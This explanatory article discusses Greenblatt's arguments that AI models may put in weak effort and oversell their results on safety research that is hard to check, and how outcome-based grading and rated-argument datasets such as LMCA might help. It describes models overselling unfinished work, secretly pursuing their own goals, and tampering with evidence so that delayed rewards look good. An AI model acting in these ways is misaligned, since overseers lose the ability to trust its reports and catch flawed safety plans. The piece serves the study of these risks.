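Engineers can often find out within minutes whether a program runs or a change makes training faster. Safety researchers also run experiments with clear results, such as measuring how often a model refuses harmful requests. But some of their central questions have no such test, including whether a method that controls today's models would still control much more capable ones. If models work less carefully where checking is hard, they will speed up engineering more than research on those questions.

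Greenblatt thinks that overselling currently harms safety work only modestly more than capabilities work, but he expects this gap to grow as companies fix the problems that matter most to customers. He thinks the lack of effort on conceptual work already harms safety work clearly more. He also argues that the danger from a model that secretly pursues its own goals depends mostly on how capable it is, not on how useful it is. If a capable model does careless safety research, people face the risk but get little help from it.

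Weak effort on work that is hard to grade matters more if AI systems take over more of the research. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* that it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and that automated research could help solve alignment. People at OpenAI still decide which ideas and results to pursue, but that is a weak safeguard if the work they see looks better than it is. Greenblatt expects that people will eventually have to hand nearly all safety research to AI systems, which would then have to judge the safety of their successors, a task that is itself very hard to check.

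Making models more honest wouldn't remove this danger. Users can notice and complain when a model oversells its work on ordinary tasks. If developers fixed that, the model might seem trustworthy but still propose, in good faith, a safety plan that is wrong in a way neither it nor its users can detect.

### Will commercial demand fix it?

Companies have strong reasons to stop their models from leaving work unfinished, because customers don't want that and the companies need reliable agents for their own research. Greenblatt accepts this and expects the more noticeable problems to improve fairly quickly. But he doubts whether the improvements will carry over to work that few customers pay for and nobody can easily check.

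How much these improvements help safety research depends on how companies make them. If companies improve how they grade programming and machine learning experiments, models may get better at those tasks without improving at conceptual safety research. A company could also direct its research towards goals that are easy to measure, which would help even less. Methods that help people supervise difficult work would carry over to some safety research, mainly where experts largely agree on what is good. The best case is training that makes models careful in general. Greenblatt thinks this would mostly or fully solve the problem, as long as the models aren't secretly working against their developers.

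He therefore recommends that safety researchers focus on the tasks that are hardest to check and leave ordinary software problems to the companies, since work on the ordinary problems would mostly speed up what the companies would have done anyway.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some work is hard to grade only at first. A forecast of next month's inflation can be graded once the actual figure is known. Code may pass review and then fail in use, and a strategy memo may contain predictions that events later confirm or contradict. A developer could store the model's answer, wait for the outcome and then compute the reward.

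Forecasts suit this method well because they are easy to produce in large numbers, many resolve quickly, and a proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities. Developers don't have to wait for outcomes if they use past events that aren't in the model's training data.

Strategic advice is harder to grade because luck matters more and there are fewer outcomes. Suppose an adviser's recommendations succeed 60% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. It takes about 200 independent outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company that makes ten major decisions a year would need about 20 years. It also can't see what would have happened if it had chosen a different option.

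Alignment research often can't be graded clearly even after a long wait. Its experimental predictions can be checked within weeks, and developers could base rewards on those results. But people may still dispute the value of a whole research programme years later. The decisive test of a plan to control a much more capable system might come only after people have relied on the plan.

Greenblatt warns that rewards based on later outcomes could also teach models to make their work look good over longer periods, including by tampering with the evidence that determines the reward. A model that learns to keep up a deception for months is more dangerous than one that learns to fool a grader for an hour.

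When the outcome won't be known in time, developers can grade the reasoning instead of the conclusion. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes a dataset for this, LMCA, which METR (2026) used in its tests of Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, LMCA contains 560 texts that defend a position, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings of those arguments. Epoch AI explains that the topics include decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, and that a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts'. The experts agreed with one another more than models agreed with them, which suggests there is a skill for models to learn. However, one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a model trained on these ratings might learn Cooper's personal judgements as well as the general skill.
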